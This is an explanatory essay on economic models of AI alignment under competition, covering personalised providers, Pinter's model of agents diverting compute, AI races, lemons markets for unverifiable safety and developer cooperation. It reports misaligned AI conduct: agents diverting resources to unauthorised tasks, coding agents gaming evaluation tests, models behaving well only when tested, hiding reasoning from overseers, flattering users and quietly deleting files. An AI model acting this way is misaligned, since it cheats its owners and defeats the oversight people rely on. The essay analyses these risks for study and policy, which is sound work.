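Real providers serve millions of people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users and finds that the protection they get from competition depends on whether a provider can treat them differently. If it can, competition protects each user separately, under a condition much like the original one. A provider that fails one user will lose her to a rival that makes her a better offer, and that offer does not affect anyone else.

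If each provider must give everyone the same model, the market can fail completely. For example, Ann and Ben might each need a fact that both providers know, and will give up on their task without it. The first provider gets a third of a point if Ann succeeds and two thirds if Ben gives up. The second gets a third if Ben succeeds and two thirds if Ann gives up. If both providers stay silent, Ann and Ben give up and each provider gets two thirds. If either provider told the truth, both users would succeed and each provider would get only a third, so both stay silent. With personalised models, the first provider would tell Ann and the second would tell Ben, because each gains from informing that user alone.

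Chatbots that remember their users can personalise in this way, while a model that anyone can download is the same for everybody. This is a problem for the counterclaim, because downloadable models are the ones outsiders can inspect most thoroughly.

A common model can still serve everyone under a stricter condition, in which each relevant provider's payoff is a mix of the users' payoffs and the provider can reveal everything it knows. The stricter condition fitted polling data less well, with errors about 40% larger. Under this condition, a single new user whose interests clash with the others' can also remove the existing users' protection, which they would keep with personalised models.

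The good result guarantees each user only the benefit of information that the relevant providers have in common, so a company with exclusive knowledge can withhold it. It also assumes that users are not misled by what their personal model tells them. Real personalisation can make an assistant better at flattering a user as well as informing her, and the theory does not account for users who enjoy being misled.

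### An agent with a project of its own

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models the conflict within a single firm. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, assumes that a company owns computing capacity and lets an AI agent decide how to use it. The agent puts an amount *a* into useful work and diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task. For example, a coding agent might work on passing its evaluation tests without writing the software the company wanted. The owner knows that the agent has an incentive to do this but cannot directly control how it uses the capacity.

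The agent's objective gives weight both to the company's profit and to a score from the unauthorised task. If it diverts anything, it continues until one more unit would be worth the same in either use:

*m*(*X*) × Π*a* = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*)

On the left, Π*a* is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work. *X* is the total that all the agents in the economy divert, and *m*(*X*) is the share of profit that companies can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits everyone. The right side is the extra score from diverting one more unit. A larger *ψ* makes the unauthorised task more attractive, and *b*₀ determines how quickly that attraction declines.

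With *ψ* = 1, *b*₀ = 0.1, Π*a* = 2 and no risk of disaster (*m* = 1), the condition becomes 2 = 1 / (0.1 + *b*), so the agent diverts 0.40. If useful work became more profitable, raising Π*a* to 2.5, the agent would divert 0.30. With Π*a* = 2 and *ψ* at 0.2 or less, it would divert nothing. An agent with a misaligned objective can therefore behave perfectly if useful work is profitable enough.

Prices push Π*a* in the right direction. When agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, less is left for useful work. Companies then want fewer workers to complement it, and wages fall. Because useful AI work is scarcer and labour is cheaper, each remaining unit of that work earns more profit. This higher return gives the agents a reason to stop diverting, even if no regulator or customer notices the diversion.

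Shared risk weakens this discipline. Pinter assumes that diversion makes a common disaster more likely, and he cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of agents doing harm outside their own company. If there is a 10% chance of losing half of all income, companies can expect to keep 95% of their profits, so *m* = 0.95. With Π*a* still at 2, the agent diverts about 0.43 instead of 0.40, because the disaster threatens the profit but not the score from the unauthorised task. (In the full model, falling wages would raise Π*a* and cancel part of the increase.) The extra diversion makes a disaster more likely, which lowers *m* further.

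This feedback is usually mild, but it can be strong enough for the same economy to reach very different outcomes. For one set of parameter values, Pinter finds that agents could divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, and that the middle outcome is unstable. In the bad outcome, agents neglect useful work because they expect a disaster to wipe out the proceeds, and their neglect makes the disaster likely.

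### Too much capacity and too little checking

Pinter then lets companies decide how much AI capacity to install, and finds that in a simple one-industry economy they generally install too much. Each company compares the cost of more capacity with its own extra profit, and treats wages and the risk of disaster as given. But when all companies expand, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more. The extra diversion raises the chance of a disaster, which threatens everyone's income and encourages further diversion. In Pinter's example, companies install 1 unit of capacity, while about 0.86 would be best for people.

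The result can reverse when there are two industries, such as one that makes devices and one that makes the software that runs on them. More AI capacity in the device industry means more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Software agents then have a stronger reason to do useful work. In Pinter's main example, companies install too little capacity in one industry and too much in the other. A small tax on capacity in the industry with too little would therefore make people worse off. A small tax on both raised welfare in all 27 combinations of assumptions that Pinter tried. To set a separate rate for each industry, a government would need much better data than anyone has.

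Companies can pay for verification checks, such as hidden tests, that make the unauthorised task less rewarding. In the example above, checks that cut *ψ* from 1 to 0.6 would halve diversion, from 0.40 to 0.20, if profits stayed the same. Pinter finds that companies may buy enough of these checks, or even too many, although some of the benefit goes to others. When every company checks more, they all do more useful work and bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. Companies would spend slightly too much on checking if there were no shared risk, but with shared risk, whether they spend too much or too little depends on how large the risk is.

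If companies buy slightly less computing power and spend the savings on verification, they produce about as much as before, but their agents divert less and the risk of a disaster falls. A rule that made developers spend a larger share of a fixed budget on safety would therefore be more promising than one that made them spend more on it, which might do little good by itself. OpenAI's new monitoring is a small voluntary example of this shift in spending.

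Prices restrain the agent only if it cares about profit. An agent that gave no weight to profit would divert everything it could, whatever happened to wages. Pinter justifies the assumption that the agent cares about profit by suggesting that revenue might pay for its computing power. The model also leaves out competition between AI suppliers, so a company cannot respond to a misaligned agent by buying a better one. Pinter suggests adding this competition later.

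Concentration among suppliers can increase or reduce diversion. If one system directed the agents of many companies, it would be more careful because it would consider that diversion endangers all of them. But it would also consider that diversion lowers the wages they all pay, which makes diverting cheaper.

Nobody has measured how much capacity real agents divert. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible numbers. The models' central guesses implied that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, with at most a 1.3% chance of a common disaster in a year. The models also proposed 36 scenarios, two of which implied a chance of disaster of about 68% and 83%. These are guesses by the kind of system under study, so they mainly show how sensitive the results are to the inputs.

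### Teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest of these models, describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model has no prices or customers. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

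A team's willingness to take risks depends on its enmity, *e*, or how much it would mind a rival's success. A team with *e* = 0 is equally happy whether it or a rival builds a safe AI, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 know each other's strength and have an enmity of 1, the weaker team can win only by being at least 0.2 less safe than the leader. It would rather accept any risk than lose, so the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2, the point at which the weaker team's safety is zero and can go no lower. The leader then wins with an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so halving the enmity in this example would reduce the chance of disaster to 60%.

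When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 1 / (*n* × *e*), again capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams. This formula and the average chance of disaster in the table both assume that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
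|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% |

More teams mean more danger because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. Teams that know they are closely matched will give up almost all of their safety to get ahead, while teams that know nothing about their relative capabilities have to allow for the possibility that the gap is large and that cutting corners would gain them little. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, two completely hostile teams without this information would take no risks at all, because differences in skill would usually decide the race.

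The result about information is a problem for some forms of transparency. Pachocki's suggestion of using perplexity as a shared measure would let developers see how close their rivals were, which is dangerous in this model unless the limit attached to the measure binds everyone. Information about safeguards is different, because a team that could see its rival taking precautions would have less reason to abandon its own. A regulator might therefore do better to publish how well developers control their models than how capable those models are.

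The race model depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the model applies to any technology in which the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can speed up by relaxing its precautions. So far, the winner has not taken everything in the AI market. Many businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the leader has already changed once. Armies, or a company that expects its AI to design the next AI, may have better reason to think that a small lead will last.

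Safety work can help developers compete as well as slow them down. A commenter quoted in *AI arms race*, a page on the forum LessWrong, argued that teams need some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. InstructGPT is an example, since the training that made it easier to steer also made it more popular. But developers will do this kind of work anyway. The race model concerns the remaining precautions, which take time and add nothing a customer would notice.

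### Safety that buyers cannot inspect

Customers may want those precautions and still not get them. The economist George Akerlof explained why in *The Market for "Lemons"*, a 1970 paper about used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a car that keeps breaking down). Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price based on the average car. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who stop selling. Average quality then falls, buyers offer even less, and eventually only lemons may be left.

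An example with invented numbers shows how this would work for AI. A carefully built model is worth $100 to a customer and costs $80 to supply. A careless one is worth $50 and costs $30. If customers could tell them apart, developers could sell both at a profit. If they can't, and half the models are careful, customers will pay at most $75, the average value. Careful developers then lose $5 on every sale and leave the market, and the price falls to $50. Careful developers can stay in the market only if at least 60% of the models are careful, which raises the average value to the $80 they need to cover their costs.

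A used car is already good or bad when its owner sells it, but an AI developer chooses how careful to be. Even in a market where 90% of models are carefully built, any developer could save $50 per customer by taking less care and still charge the same price. Unless developers who do this eventually get a bad reputation, the share of carefully built models will keep shrinking.

Customers themselves suffer the harm from this failure and would pay to avoid it, so it is not an externality. Making them liable for their AI's mistakes would not solve the problem, because a buyer who bears the whole loss still can't tell which model to buy.

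Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as ways markets cope when buyers cannot judge quality. A guarantee works because it costs a careful seller less than a careless one. Suppose the careful model fails badly for one customer in 100 and the careless one for one in ten, and a developer promises $1,000 for each failure. The promise costs a careful developer an average of $10 per customer and a careless one $100. If customers will pay $100 for a model with this guarantee, the careful developer makes $10 on each sale. A careless developer would lose $30, so it will not offer the guarantee, and customers can tell the two apart without inspecting the models.

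Guarantees are weakest for the worst failures, since a developer cannot pay out more than it owns. They also depend on someone noticing the failure. If an agent quietly deletes another team's file, no one may ever file a claim.

Outside inspection addresses the problem more directly. In the example, a careful developer would pay up to $20 a sale for an inspection that customers trusted, so a market for inspection could fund itself. Gray Swan's tracker does something like this for cheating. But an inspector who depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, and customers may not know which inspectors are strict, which would create a lemons problem in the market for inspections.

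Unlike a used car, an AI model that can tell it is being tested may behave well for the inspector and differently for the customer. Mills's sources said that some of the strongest unreleased models hid their reasoning from the people checking them. Inspection may therefore become less reliable for the models whose faults would do the most damage.

### Getting rivals to cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield looked for remedies that developers themselves could provide. They argued that customers, courts and regulators usually give companies good reasons to make safe products, but that these pressures may be too weak for AI, partly because outsiders know little about how safe a system is, and that this could lead to a race to the bottom. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate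 AI Safety Risks*, quotes their description of this race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each developer thinks it is in its own interest to defect.

In a small game with made-up payoffs, two developers each decide whether to do some expensive safety work. If both do it, each gets 10. If neither does, each gets 4. If only one does it, that developer gets 0 and the other gets 12. Both will skip the work, because skipping gives each a higher payoff whatever the other does.

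Customers or regulators might punish a developer that skips safety work while its rival does it, cutting its payoff from 12 to 8. A developer will then do the work if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. If developers also share the cost of safety research, so that a developer that does the work alone gets 2 instead of 0, a chance of just over one half is enough.

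Askell and her colleagues argued that developers cooperate more easily when they trust each other more, gain more when everyone is careful, lose less when they are careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and lose more when nobody is careful. Each of these five factors corresponds to a number in this game. They proposed correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, such as exaggerated claims of an arms race. They also wanted developers to work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to outside oversight, and reward companies that meet high safety standards.

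Oversight does the most to fix the lemons problem because it lets customers and rivals see what a developer actually does. It also makes developers less tempted to break promises, since those that skip the work are more likely to get caught. Shared research helps even if nobody can verify anything, but only by making the work cheaper.

Felstead lists ways developers could cooperate directly, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents and near misses to each other, sharing computing power for safety work, and pausing together if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Felstead worries that competition law could obstruct such cooperation, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell, and a joint pause is very close to that. Even if a court would approve a pause, fear of an investigation might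 stop companies from trying. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what the law allows. Felstead wants Congress or the regulators to create clear exceptions for safety work.

Such exceptions need to be narrow, because rivals allowed to discuss when to release their models could also use the discussion to keep prices high or shut out a newcomer. In Collina and colleagues' theory, that newcomer might be the provider whose different bias users need.

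### Who can choose the better AI

The optimistic models differ from the pessimistic ones mainly in assuming that people who would gain from a better-behaved AI can recognise it and choose it in time. Collina and colleagues assume that their user can fully do both. If the judge could not tell an honest adviser from a dishonest one, the prosecution would gain nothing by being honest, and the judge would be like a buyer in Akerlof's market who cannot tell good products from bad. Pinter's model falls between the two groups, because wages and prices restrain the agents without anyone watching them, but the people exposed to a common disaster have no say in how much capacity each company installs. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, nobody can choose a better-behaved AI, because the fastest team's AI arrives first and everyone else has to live with it.
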